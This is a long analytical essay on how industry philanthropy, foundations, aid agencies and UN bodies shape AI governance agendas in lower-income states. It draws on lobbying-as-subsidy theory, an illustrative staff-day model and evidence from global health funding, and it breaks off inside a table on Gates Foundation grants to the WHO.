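# Industry Philanthropy and AI Governance Capacity in Lower-Income States

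## Who pays for AI governance capacity in lower-income states

Many poorer countries are writing their first rules for artificial intelligence, and outsiders pay for a good part of the work. AI companies, private foundations, aid agencies and United Nations bodies fund courses for officials, drafting help, research and meetings. Most of these countries are lower-income states, meaning those the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income.

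An official in a small digital ministry in a lower-income state might have a few months to draft AI rules, with no lawyer who knows software and no budget for consultants. She may be able to take a free online course, such as the one the African Development Bank launched in September 2026 for public servants across the continent. The bank's statement, *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (allAfrica, 2026), names Google and Apolitical, a learning platform for governments, as suppliers of the platform and content. Foreign partners may also hold a workshop on her draft. In Gabon, an upper-middle-income state, officials and development partners reviewed the draft national strategy before the government moved to finalise it, as Whitehead reported in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (2026). She could also travel to Nairobi for a course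 that ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, advertises for officials and regulators. The European Union pays for rooms and meals, but not flights.

All of this is useful to her, but it also puts subjects other people chose in front of her during the months when she decides what the rules will cover.

Governance capacity is the staff, knowledge, money and legal powers a state needs to make and enforce rules on AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives two examples of regulators enforcing older laws on AI. In 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises for digital identification, and Senegal's data protection commission refused a company's request to monitor its employees by facial recognition. Even without needing an AI act, each regulator needed a mandate and people who could judge the product.

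Industry philanthropy means money, staff time, services or credits that a company or its foundation donates. The term excludes the Gates Foundation because Microsoft does not run it, even though the fortune behind it came from Microsoft.

Agenda setting determines which problems officials spend time on, before anyone argues about solutions. *Corporate practices and health* (Madureira Lima and Galea, 2018) takes its account of agenda setting from the political theorist Steven Lukes, who distinguished three forms of power. The first is power over decisions, and the second is power over what counts as an issue. The third and least visible form keeps a conflict of interest from surfacing, because the weaker party has come to want what suits the stronger. On this account, a lack of complaints proves little, since an official who has never heard of a risk will not object when a course leaves it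 out.

Agenda capture is a lasting shift in a government's priorities towards those of a funder and away from those it would have chosen with the same resources and no conditions. Nobody can observe what the government would have chosen, so claims of capture rest on comparisons with other countries, other periods, or some outside measure of need. Dependency is a state's inability to keep a function running if an outside funder or supplier withdraws. It can occur without agenda capture, for example if a government keeps full control of its priorities but loses its AI unit when a grant ends.

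### The funders and their stake in the rules

Funders are best sorted by what a strict AI law would cost them. An AI or chip company would lose sales, take on compliance work, or both. Some of the giving comes through the staff who handle relations with governments. When Intel and the African Development Bank agreed to train 30,000 government officials and three million other Africans in AI skills, Intel's director of government affairs represented the company in the photograph, according to TechTrends. His job title indicates that the government affairs staff treat the training as their responsibility, though it does not prove that their budget pays for it.

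Corporate foundations have a less direct commercial interest than their parent companies. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funds AI training for 3,000 young Kenyans. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) lists that programme as evidence that Kenya has begun to implement its national AI strategy, so a company's charity has become part of how observers assess a government's performance. Google.org doesn't sell anything, but its parent company does, and their shared name gives the foundation an indirect stake in how officials see the company.

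Foundations built on technology fortunes have no product under regulation. The Gates Foundation supports a World Bank pilot with Malawi's government and local media houses to build a national library of language data. Luminate, set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, backs work on data and AI governance in several African countries. A smaller group of funders focuses mainly on catastrophic risk from AI. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. These funders can still have a stake in the industry. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and the Gates Foundation works directly with OpenAI in Horizon 1000, a partnership with the governments of Rwanda, Kenya, Nigeria and upper-middle-income South Africa to bring AI tools into 1,000 clinics (Cheney, 2026, *UN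 tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*).

Aid agencies answer to governments that have or want AI industries of their own. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO) and its French counterpart paid for a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 where officials from 12 African countries discussed their AI policies. Germany's GIZ and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) fund similar work. They are open about their motives. According to an IDRC policy paper, research in Africa "builds a stronger future partner for Canada". Japan has promised to train 30,000 African AI experts, with graduates expected to move between African start-ups and Japanese corporations. Both examples are from TechCabal's *How foreign governments and Big Tech are racing to shape Africa's AI*.

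UN bodies have no products to sell and no home industry to support, but some channel contributions from companies. In *Africa Centre of Competence for Digital and Artificial Intelligence Skilling*, the Kenya office of the UN Development Programme (UNDP) describes a centre it created with Kenya's ICT ministry and Microsoft to train public servants from across Africa. To officials who enrol, the training appears to be a UN course. Other UN training doesn't involve a company. For example, the Joint SDG Fund, a UN fund, supports a programme in which UNESCO and the Kenya School of Government aim to reach 20,000 officials with a course from UNESCO and Oxford.

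Knowing who pays for training does not tell us what officials learn, since public money can support training on private companies' products. *African Development Bank Backs Ai Training to Boost Agenda 2063 Implementation*, on allAfrica, describes a five-day workshop in Lusaka, supported by the Bank, where representatives of African Union member states practised on ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Perplexity.

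### How many states have a strategy, and what stands behind it

The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, gives the best dated count for Africa in *AI governance in Africa*, a case study that grew out of the Nairobi workshop. Its table of adopted strategies, current to April 2026, lists 17 countries, fewer than a third of the African Union's 55 members. Algeria, Libya and Mauritius are upper-middle-income, which leaves 14 lower-income states.

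The number is approximate. The OECD lists Lesotho both as an adopter and as still working on its policy. It lists Zimbabwe twice, under 2023 and 2026, though Onunwa and Shehu reported that Zimbabwe was still at the drafting stage in October 2025. Pan African Review's *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa's AI Moment* gives a count of "at least 20", but includes policy frameworks as well as strategies. Onunwa and Shehu found about 34 countries with no AI policy or roadmap.

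The list has kept changing since April. In November, Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles to guide its 2026–2030 strategy (Whitehead, *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*, 2026), but this does not add a country to the list. Gabon would be the eighteenth country on it. South Africa withdrew its policy in April, and the World Bank's map of economies with a national strategy now omits it (Whitehead, *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*, 2026).

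A strategy is a cheap thing to publish compared with an office that can carry it out. Onunwa and Shehu scored 20 countries on twelve criteria and found that only a few governments have dedicated, multi-year AI budgets. Most rely on donors or on general technology allocations that ministries can easily divert. The budgets that do exist are instructive:

- Ethiopia gave its Artificial Intelligence Institute 1.13 billion birr, about $7.7 million, in July 2025, a rise of 42% in a year. The institute's main task is to develop tools, such as software for detecting breast cancer.
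- Kenya committed KSh 152 billion, about $1.1 billion, up to 2030, mostly for infrastructure.
- Mauritius set aside Rs 25 million, a little over half a million dollars, for AI in the public sector.

None of the three is mainly for supervising AI. Governments that find their own funds tend to spend them on building and using the technology, so outside funders face little competition when they pay for making and enforcing rules.

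The World Bank reports that 43% of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagree that their budgets are adequate, against 15% in high-income countries. In a separate assessment of 53 economies, it found that all income groups fell short of the minimum practices needed for implementation and enforcement, even where the laws were sound. Richer states have the same problem to a lesser degree, though the difference is large for a ministry with three people. Italy's data protection regulator, for example, fined the American firm Clearview AI €20 million, but the fine remains unenforced.

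The evidence on staffing is descriptive. Onunwa and Shehu count 35 African countries with data protection laws but few whose regulators have the technical skill to audit an algorithm. The OECD adds that skilled people leave and that most countries are only starting to set up clear mandates and coordination between ministries. In one sign of institution-building, Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026. Whitehead, in *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (2026), called it the first dedicated AI institution in Africa, although Ethiopia's institute already reported to its prime minister. The World Bank calls the opposite case isomorphic mimicry, in which a country adopts other countries' best practice without the means to enforce it. Donor-funded drafting can produce this, because a document is easier to deliver within a grant period than a working inspectorate.

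### Why companies give and why governments accept

Companies describe their giving as a matter of inclusion. *Google unveils new African investments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that James Manyika, a senior vice-president, warned at Google's cloud summit in Johannesburg in mid-2026 against letting the digital divide become an AI divide. At the summit, Google also announced a connectivity hub in the Eastern Cape that will expand local computing capacity. Manyika described a year of free access to Google's best AI tools for students in six countries, and work with the African Union Commission to bring Gemini to universities in all 55 member states. The aim of inclusion may be sincere, but these gifts can also help sales, because people who learn on a product are the most likely to ask for it later. The market is small today, at about 2.5% of the world's by TechCabal's figures, but it is attractive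 because it is expected to grow to $16.5 billion by 2030.

The motive of influencing regulation is harder to document. Some training presents regulation as a step towards adoption. UNECA, the UN's Economic Commission for Africa, offers a course called AI Sprinters to members of parliament and ministries. The course lists a lack of regulatory clarity as a barrier to using AI and cloud services, along with poor infrastructure and missing skills. It also promises help with responsible AI policies, so it is not simply against rules, but its standard is the speed of adoption.

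An opinion piece in Pan African Review argues that lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google led Brazil, an upper-middle-income country, to remove content recommendation algorithms from the high-risk category in its AI bill in 2025. It also argues that African states with weaker regulators are more exposed to such lobbying. The example concerns lobbying rather than gifts, but it does establish that firms now giving to African governments have strong views about what AI laws should contain. The World Bank quotes an Anthropic co-founder, Christopher Olah, on incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". Evidence of motive alone does not show whether a free course ever softened a particular rule.

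Fear is part of why governments accept these offers. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, told Cheney of an intense feeling among developing countries that "we don't want to be left out of this technology", having missed the earlier industrial revolutions. The offers are also free at the point of use, while aid is shrinking and domestic money is scarce. Officials want rules partly so that their governments can use AI, which suits the donors. In a World Bank survey, about 43% of respondents in low- and lower-middle-income economies named the absence of policies, frameworks and standards as a constraint on their own government's use of AI. A ministry that cannot buy AI tools until it has a policy will take help with the policy from whoever can supply it soonest.

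### Two comparisons from global health

Foundations and companies have paid for public health in poorer countries for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects. These givers are of two quite different kinds, and much confusion in the debate about AI comes from treating them as the same.

The Gates Foundation is the main example of a funder without a regulated product of its own. Madureira Lima and Galea argue that foundations gain a say in international health priorities by financing the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the large vaccine and disease funds, and that these priorities may not match those of the receiving country. They point to the low priority that the Gates Foundation gave to non-communicable diseases such as diabetes and heart disease, despite their growing share of illness. With such a funder, the expected distortion is that problems outside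 its interests get less attention. But even the Gates Foundation had a financial interest in companies whose products affect health, since Madureira Lima and Galea cite research showing that its endowment held significant shares in McDonald's and Coca-Cola.

Alcohol and soft-drink companies differ because health ministries tax and restrict what they sell, so their giving is expected to weaken the rules on their own products. Madureira Lima and Galea recount that in Britain a coalition of food and drink companies drafted the government's Change4Life campaign against obesity, and that contributions in kind from industry brought fattening foods into schools. Tobacco firms, an extreme case, paid for programmes to stop young people smoking. There is no evidence that the programmes reduced smoking, but they made the companies look responsible and drew effort away from measures that work.

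AI companies and their foundations resemble the drinks makers, because the laws that officials are learning to write will bind them or their parent companies. Luminate, the Gates Foundation and the safety-focused funders resemble the health foundations. The main concern with them is which risks they leave out, and a funder focused on catastrophic risk can crowd a small ministry's agenda as much as one focused on economic growth. Horizon 1000 belongs to both groups because it combines a foundation and an AI company in one project. Aid agencies resemble the health foundations until companies in their home country want something. Tied aid is the precedent. In 1986, after lobbying by soybean growers, the US Congress barred assistance to foreign crops that might compete with American exports. UN bodies resemble whoever supplies their content.

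The comparison with drinks companies has limits. A health ministry wants people to drink less alcohol and can learn about liver disease without a brewer's help. An AI ministry usually wants hospitals and tax offices to use more AI, and the World Bank notes that expertise is concentrated in a few firms. An AI regulator therefore loses more than a health regulator does by refusing company help. This is an argument for accepting some help, but also a reason to expect companies to have more influence over a regulator that accepts it.

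The comparison with foundations is difficult because AI risks have no agreed unit of harm. Health researchers can compare a donor's spending with the burden of each disease, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), and see which diseases it neglects. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. A ministry has no equivalent figures for checking whether a funder that prioritises work on deepfakes over workplace surveillance, or on runaway AI systems over both, has judged the balance of harm correctly.

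## How a free service can change what a ministry works on

Suppose an official worries equally about deepfakes and about software that monitors workers, and a funder offers her ministry a free expert on deepfakes. She will probably do more about deepfakes because that work now costs her ministry less, even though nobody has changed her mind or asked her for a favour.

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) theorise that lobbying in the US Congress works as a subsidy, meaning free information, labour or expertise that lets officials do more on the issues the giver cares about. Their theory tries to explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on members who already agree with them, which looks like a waste of time if a lobbyist's job is to win people over.

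### Subsidy, persuasion and exchange

Lobbying is hard to explain as mainly persuasion, because lobbyists would then concentrate on undecided members. It is also hard to explain as mainly an exchange of campaign money for votes, because lobbyists would have little reason to pay members whose votes they already had, and neither side could enforce the bargain. The prices are also oddly low. Hall and Deardorff cite an estimate that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by adding only $180 to their contributions. Public interest groups with no campaign money to offer get meetings too.

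All this makes sense if lobbying is a subsidy. Influencing a policy takes work, and a member of Congress cares about several policies but has too few staff to work on them all. A lobbyist knows one issue well and can supply analysis, draft amendments and news of what other members are planning. The lobbyist does best to give this help to a member who already shares the aim, because she will use it. The help lets her do more on that issue without changing her preferences.

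How much her work shifts depends on the form of the help. With what Hall and Deardorff call a simple grant, the lobbyist gives her finished work, such as a speech she was going to write anyway, and she spends the time saved as she likes. In their equations, each donated day adds to the lobbyist's issue only in proportion to the share of her time she already gave it. If that share was 30%, and a day's work achieves the same amount on every issue, a donated day adds 0.3 of a day to that issue and 0.7 of a day to her other work.

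With a matching grant, the lobbyist gives more help when the legislator's own staff put in more time. A donated day then adds 0.3 + 0.7σ days to the lobbyist's issue, where σ (sigma) measures how readily the legislator trades progress on one issue for progress on another. At σ = 1, the issue gains one day and her other work is unaffected. At σ = 2, it gains 1.7 days, of which 0.7 comes out of her other work. Hall and Deardorff think matching is more realistic, because a lobbyist usually has to work through a member's office. A policy workshop is similar, because it achieves nothing unless the ministry sends people.

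"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" concludes that "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." When a lobbyist's help draws a legislator to one issue, whatever was lowest on her list gets dropped, and she may never find out what it was. An official whose ministry accepts a free expert could likewise sincerely deny that the funder had influenced her.

Applying the theory to ministries in lower-income states is an inference. Hall and Miler later extended it from lawmaking to legislators' oversight of government agencies, but that work also concerns American politicians. Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators can easily tell what a group wants, since groups publish their positions and a lobbyist caught lying loses access. This assumption fits AI ministries badly, because an official on a UN course backed by a company may not know whose priorities shaped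 the syllabus.

### Direct lobbying: the Brazilian AI bill

Direct lobbying usually has a narrower target than a free service, often a single clause. In December 2024, for example, Brazil's Senate removed recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list in the country's AI bill (Pan African Review wrongly dates the change to 2025). According to Núcleo's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024), Eduardo Gomes, the senator in charge of the text, accepted the amendment from his colleague Marcos Rogério. Without it, the algorithms behind YouTube, TikTok and Meta's platforms would have faced duties on data transparency and discriminatory bias.

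The bill is still not law, according to the latest reports. In June 2026 the president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, put off a vote until he had an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The lower house was still preparing its own version, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026).

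There is good evidence that companies had access to the senators. In March 2024 a Brazilian delegation met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in Washington. Two senators on the trip then submitted dozens of amendments, some identically worded, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*. Sources in the Senate told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies drafted amendments for senators.

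The evidence that lobbying caused this particular change is weaker. *Brazil*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinationals, recounts that companies fought an earlier bill on disinformation with a public campaign that called it a "censorship law". On the AI bill, they worked through trade associations and law firms, and Núcleo found their activity hard to trace in public records. Núcleo's separate report on the high-risk rules relied on unnamed participants for its account of what the technology giants had opposed.

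Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* describes how the national confederation of industry got worker protections removed from the November 2024 draft. But industry lost on copyright when the Senate's president rejected every amendment on the subject, including those that would have let AI companies train on online content without paying. Copyright has since become the most contentious part of the bill, according to The Rio Times.

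Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change minds only when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. A Senate vote on a disputed bill can meet those conditions, but drafting amendments for a sympathetic senator is a subsidy, so the Brazilian case was probably a mixture of persuasion and subsidy. It differs from a free course mainly in that it left evidence. Reporters could compare drafts because the clause existed before someone removed it. If a ministry spends its drafting months on other subjects, it may never write a clause on recommendation algorithms, and reporters will have no deletion to find.

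### A model in staff-days

The following illustrative model uses invented numbers. A ministry divides its staff-days between issue A and issue B, which it values equally. It tries to maximize the product of the days spent on each, so without help it splits its time evenly. A donor then offers 40 staff-days that the ministry can use only on A.

Suppose a ministry has 100 days of staff time and would spend 50 on each of two issues, A and B. A donor then gives it 40 days of work that must go to A. If the ministry spends 30 of its own days on A and 70 on B, each issue gets 70 days in total. The split stays equal because the ministry offset the donor's condition by moving 20 of its own days from A to B.

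A ministry with 20 days of its own would have spent 10 each on issues A and B. If a donor gives it 40 days that can only be spent on A, the ministry can move its own 10 days from A to B, leaving 40 days on A and 20 on B. B gains 10 days from the gift. But if the 40 days had come with no conditions, the ministry would have spent 30 on each issue. Under the definition of agenda capture, which is based on that comparison, B is 10 days short.

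Accepting help also takes time, because officials have to attend workshops, brief consultants and write reports. If this uses 15 of the small ministry's 20 days, the time left for B falls from 10 days to 5. The ministry would still accept, because by its own reckoning it is better off with the help (40 × 5 = 200) than without it (10 × 10 = 100).

| Ministry's own days | No gift (A / B) | Gift, taking part costs nothing (A / B) | Gift, taking part costs 15 days (A / B) |
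|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 / 50 | 70 / 70 | 62.5 / 62.5 |
| 50 | 25 / 25 | 45 / 45 | 40 / 35 |
| 30 | 15 / 15 | 40 / 30 | 40 / 15 |
| 20 | 10 / 10 | 40 / 20 | 40 / 5 |

The agenda becomes skewed once the ministry has fewer days left to allocate than the donor has given, and the skew grows as the state's own capacity shrinks. If taking part takes 15 days, B gets fewer days than it did before the gift in any ministry with fewer than 30 days of its own. A ministry with fewer than about 17 days would do better, by its own standard, to refuse the gift.

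These results rest on strong assumptions:

- Every staff-day is equally useful, and any official can work on either issue. In practice, the workshop may take the only person who understands software.
- The 15 days spent on taking part achieve nothing on A. If they counted as work on A, the smallest ministry would end at 55 and 5.
- The ministry knows about both issues. If nobody there has heard of B, it will get no attention however many staff there are.
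- The gift leaves no skills behind. If the donor's 40 days taught officials things they could later use on B, the ministry's own capacity would grow and the skew would shrink. Whether training does this depends on what the course covers and who stays in the job.

The model also takes the offer as given, but funders choose whom to help. Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will favour the most productive offices, because the same help achieves more there. If AI funders do the same, the smallest ministries will receive the fewest offers, although a gift would skew their agendas most.

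### What US data show about corporate giving

The best causal evidence on whether companies use charity for political ends comes from the United States, where company foundations list their grants in public tax filings. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) studied 324 foundations linked to large US companies from 1998 to 2014. They identified the issues each company spent the most money lobbying on and the congressional committees that handle those issues. They then tested whether the company's foundation gave more to charities in a Congress member's district when that member joined one of those committees.

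Companies may give more to some districts for innocent reasons, such as having employees there. Bertrand and colleagues therefore compared how much each foundation gave to the same district at different times. Their strictest test also controlled for anything that changed in a given Congress for the whole district or the whole foundation.

In that test, a 1% rise in the number of relevant issues a member covered was associated with a 0.040% rise in charitable giving to the district and a 0.637% rise in donations from the company's political action committee, which funds election campaigns. Bertrand and colleagues treat campaign donations as wholly political, so they divide the first figure by the second and estimate that 6.3% of corporate charity is political. That share of the $18 billion US companies gave to charity in 2014 is about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what their political action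 committees gave to candidates in a year.

The 6.3% estimate depends on the assumption that a committee seat raises the political value of charity and of campaign donations by the same proportion. If it raises the value of campaign donations twice as much, the estimate doubles to 12.6%. The highest estimate across all specifications is 15.9%, which still leaves more than four-fifths of the giving with no detectable political motive.

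In a second test, a charity with a member of Congress on its board was over four times as likely to receive corporate grants as charities of similar size and sector in the same state. These results don't measure what the companies got in return.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to measuring what donors get in return. US agencies must publish proposed rules and consider public comments. The researchers matched corporate grants with comments that companies and non-profits filed between 2003 and 2016. In the year of a donation or the year after, the non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule on which its donor had also commented than was usual for the same pair. In the strictest test, the figure was 46%, and donations made after the comments showed no such link. This timing makes it less likely that long-standing shared interests explain the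 result. The pair's comments also became more alike after a donation, but only by about 6% of a standard deviation, and that estimate is statistically weak.

The agencies appear to have paid attention to the grantees' comments. When a recent grantee commented on the same rule as its donor, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment by 16% of a standard deviation. It also cited the company 33% more often, though this result covers only agencies that regularly name commenters. The study measures changes in the agency's discussion, so it does not show that the rule itself changed. Bertrand and colleagues add that they cannot observe every contact between a company and a regulator, although controlling for lobbying spending barely changed the estimates.

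On the harsher of their two readings, companies buy comments from non-profits. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed comments copied word for word from the lobbying materials of a power company that had given it $225,000, and the state regulator cited them. On the milder reading, companies find non-profits that already agree with them and pay for them to comment, which is a subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense. Even then the regulator may be misled, because the comment looks independent and the regulator does not know that the company paid for it.

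These studies establish that the largest US companies, a group that includes Google, Microsoft and Intel, direct some of their charity according to political need. They don't provide a percentage that applies to Kenya or Malawi. The 6.3% figure is based on seats on congressional committees, and the data end in 2016, before the current wave of AI. The tax filings also omit companies' direct gifts, and AI companies give ministries much of their help as staff time, courses and software.

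The effect could be larger in a lower-income state. In the US studies, the gift went to a charity, which then had to please a politician or write to a regulator. An AI company can help a ministry directly, and the ministry may have few other experts to consult. The links in *Hall of Mirrors* were also generally stronger in concentrated industries, and a handful of firms hold the AI expertise. But the effect could also be smaller, because these markets are small and a company has less to gain from influencing their rules.

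The closest parallel outside the rich countries is a tobacco case that Bertrand and colleagues take from company documents. British American Tobacco supported a liver charity in Beijing. The charity was to lobby China's health ministry, to shift public health concern from smoking to problems such as hepatitis. Hepatitis deserved attention, and a ministry could have accepted the charity's help in good faith. The documents show what the company intended, but not whether the ministry's priorities changed.

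### How capture would look from outside

A ministry that works on a funder's topic may already have wanted to do so. The table lists what an observer would expect to see if funding were capturing the ministry's agenda, and what they would expect if it were only meeting existing demand.

| What to check | If capture is occurring | If funding meets existing demand |
|---|---|---|
| Plans from before the offer | The topic is absent or ranks low, then rises after the offer | The topic already ranks high, perhaps with a failed budget request |
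| The ministry's own staff | They join the funded work and leave other subjects | They move to subjects that nobody funds |
| Requests for help | The ministry asks for help on one subject and receives it on another | The funder supplies what the ministry asked for |
| Similar countries with different funders | Priorities differ in line with the funders' interests | Priorities follow local harms and complaints |
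| Rules that would cost the funder money | Drafts omit them or repeat the funder's wording | Drafts include them over the funder's objections |
| After the funding ends | The funder's topic keeps its place while more pressing local problems wait | The ministry reorders its work as local needs change |

Any one of these signs can mislead. A ministry may put a topic in its plan because it knows donors like it. Funders also look for officials who already agree with them, so a minister can truthfully say the topic was her own idea even as the rest of her agenda shrinks.

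How the ministry assigns its own staff is probably the most informative sign of whether a donor has captured its agenda. In the model, a ministry that is free to balance its agenda moves its staff off the subject the donor is paying for. Health donors worry about a similar shift in government money, which they call crowding out. When the concern is agenda capture, the shift is reassuring because it means the ministry is still setting its own priorities.

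To check this, someone would need a dated list of priorities from before the offer and a record of who worked on what. Such records can be hard to get, even for professional reporters. When Núcleo asked Brazil's Senate who had visited during the last committee sessions on the AI bill, the security department refused, saying that visitors' names were protected personal data.

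## Earmarked grants and the choice of problems

Outsiders can follow a donor's money more easily than a ministry's staff time. Researchers in global health have tracked donors' money for decades, because large donors report what their grants are for. Donors earmark much of this money, meaning the recipient may spend it only on a purpose the donor names. The 40 donated staff-days in the model above were also earmarked.

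### How a donor's topic becomes a ministry's priority

The clearest account of the process concerns malaria. In *Competing interests, clashing ideas and institutionalizing influence*, Parkhurst, Ghilardi and colleagues (2020) analysed interviews with 177 officials, donors, charity staff and researchers in seven African countries and at global agencies.

Donors often choose the problem before they talk to the government. An official in the Democratic Republic of Congo said that "when a partner arrives, he has already made his budget and schedule". A policy maker interviewed for *Obstacles to advancing women’s health in Mozambique* described telling donors that the country needed to fight diarrhoea, and hearing that it was not a priority for them.

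Ministries then write proposals to fit. The Global Fund, which pools donors' money for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, requires a national malaria plan before a country can apply, so formally the country chooses first, but officials know what the fund prefers to buy. One in Malawi complained that bed nets get high priority and campaigns to get people to sleep under them get the lowest, so nets go to waste. Parkhurst and colleagues also cite a review of malaria plans in 22 countries, which found that most targets followed global goals and not the country's own past results. In Nigeria, according to an interviewee in *National malaria vector control policy*, the chance of Global Fund money speeds up policy changes. A ministry that limits its requests to what it expects the fund to buy will seem to have received exactly what it asked for.

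Earmarked grants draw staff towards the work they fund. Uganda and Mali created a post in their malaria programmes to coordinate Global Fund grants. Health managers in Mozambique, quoted in *Vertical funding, non-governmental organizations, and health system strengthening*, valued money for single diseases and credited it with successes. They also said that it left other services short and that public health workers were leaving for charities that paid far more.

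Earmarked money also affects which problems have good data. A Kenyan official told Parkhurst and colleagues that HIV had the strongest data because its programme could pay to review, print and distribute data collection forms. These systems can outlast their usefulness. *Aligning vertical interventions to health systems* describes how an earmarked grant from the national treasury helped keep a separate HIV monitoring system in place in South Africa, an upper-middle-income state. The treasury, like foreign donors, wanted to see where its money went, so the problem comes from earmarking itself as well as from who does it.

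Better data make a problem look easier to solve. Jailobaeva, Falconer and colleagues (2021), in *An analysis of policy and funding priorities of global actors*, give several reasons why donors avoid noncommunicable diseases such as cancer, diabetes and heart disease. One is a lack of data on which treatments and policies are worth their cost, whereas infectious diseases have cheap, well-tested programmes. This looks circular, since some of the data are missing because nobody paid to collect them. None of these studies followed a single disease through every step, so the full sequence is inferred from separate evidence.

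### What officials and villagers said about HIV money

Interviews in five African countries give a more mixed picture. In *How countries cope with competing demands and expectations*, Jenniskens, Tiendrebeogo and colleagues (2012) analysed 258 interviews and 45 group discussions from 2010. A Ghanaian official's comment supports the case for distortion: "If funding is made available, we will never say 'no' to it", whether or not it covered a priority.

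In Madagascar, where 0.13% of people had HIV, most of those interviewed still named it as a priority. One community leader explained that people heard about AIDS all the time because information campaigns had become a routine part of community meetings. This could be an example of Lukes's third form of power, in which people come to want what suits the stronger party, or it could be ordinary caution about a disease that had devastated other countries.

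Ghana is a better test because national officials and villagers disagreed. Most national planners and donors listed HIV as a top priority, while most community members and district health workers did not. One villager wanted the government to stop the AIDS programmes and spend the money on piped water, hospitals and schools. The people closest to the donors shared the donors' priorities. But planners also had forecasts of how the epidemic might spread, which villagers probably did not have.

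The evidence that HIV work crowded out other health work is weak. Resentment was strongest in Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Ghana, where HIV spending per person was only 2% to 8% of health spending per person. In Malawi, where the ratio was 14%, people complained less. One Ghanaian official credited the Global Fund's money with saving the health system from collapse. But a spending ratio doesn't measure the hours planners spent on HIV, and the staff-day model suggests that a small ministry runs out of hours first.

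Governments have some room to push back. A Kenyan official told Parkhurst and colleagues that donors must fund what is in the national malaria strategy. *Development assistance, donor–recipient dynamic, and domestic policy*, a study of two programmes in China, cites research showing that recipients use foreign aid to legitimise plans they already had. But *Critical barriers to sustainable capacity strengthening in global health* reports workshop participants' accounts of donors who, when local experts objected, took the programme to someone more senior.

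A shift in priorities can also be an improvement. In Ghana, donors pressed for HIV work with sex workers and men who have sex with men, groups that were awkward for a ministry to help because of the criminal law. An AI ministry might be equally slow to examine its own government's use of facial recognition, and an earmarked grant may be the only money for that work. A lasting shift of this kind would still count as agenda capture, because the definition depends on who chose the priority, not on whether the choice was good.

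### Dollars per year of healthy life

The best-known measurement of the skew comes from the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman. He examined grants from 42 major donors between 1996 and 2003 for 20 communicable diseases with a historically high burden, and divided annual funding for each disease by the DALYs, or years of healthy life, lost to it. *One step forward, one step sideways?* (Lexchin, 2010) reports that donors gave almost $2,500 per DALY for polio, more than 4,000 times the $0.58 they gave for acute respiratory infections such as pneumonia.

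In the abstract of a talk at the Center for Global Development, Shiffman said that respiratory infections made up over a quarter of the burden of these 20 diseases but received less than 3% of direct aid. Neither poor countries' needs nor rich countries' interests fully explained the pattern, and he suggested that donors might be copying one another.

Malaria was also neglected in Shiffman's data, but its funding later grew. Lexchin reports that malaria research received as little as $84 million a year in the late 1990s, and that the Gates Foundation then put in $1.2 billion from 2000. The World Health Organization's malaria chief complained that the foundation's growing dominance was stifling the diversity of scientists' views. This kind of funding can therefore leave one disease neglected and revive research on another, while narrowing the range of ideas about how to fight it.

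Stürenburg, Forster and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning*, used a language model to sort 3.7 million aid projects from 2000 to 2022 and identified $332 billion, mostly government aid, for specific groups of diseases. Noncommunicable diseases caused 59.5% of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) but received 2.5% of the money, while HIV and other sexually transmitted infections caused 6% and received 34%.

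For a given disease, the money went roughly where the need was. Countries with a heavier burden of HIV tended to get more HIV aid per person (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the correlation for malaria and neglected tropical diseases was 0.78. Donors seem to choose a disease for their own reasons and then divide the money among countries fairly sensibly. A funder of AI work could do the same, sending deepfake experts to the countries with the worst deepfake problems while nobody examined software that monitors workers.

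### The Gates Foundation's share

Critics often single out the Gates Foundation for neglecting noncommunicable diseases, but government donors neglect them too. Jailobaeva and colleagues found that these diseases received 1.84% of the foundation's health funding in 2019. They received about 1.8% of all development aid for health that year, including 0.5% of health aid from the United States and 1.7% from the United Kingdom. Because the foundation is so large, its 1.84% supplied about a tenth of all aid for these diseases, more than any single government gave. Private philanthropy as a whole paid for 41% of that aid, against 20% of aid for other health problems.

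The foundation's grants to the World Health Organization (WHO) show a stronger preference. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London examined all 640 of them from 2000 to 2024, worth $5.5 billion. According to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*, they broke down as follows, with some grants falling under more than one heading:

| Purpose | Amount | Share of the total |
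|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | $4.5 billion | over 80% |
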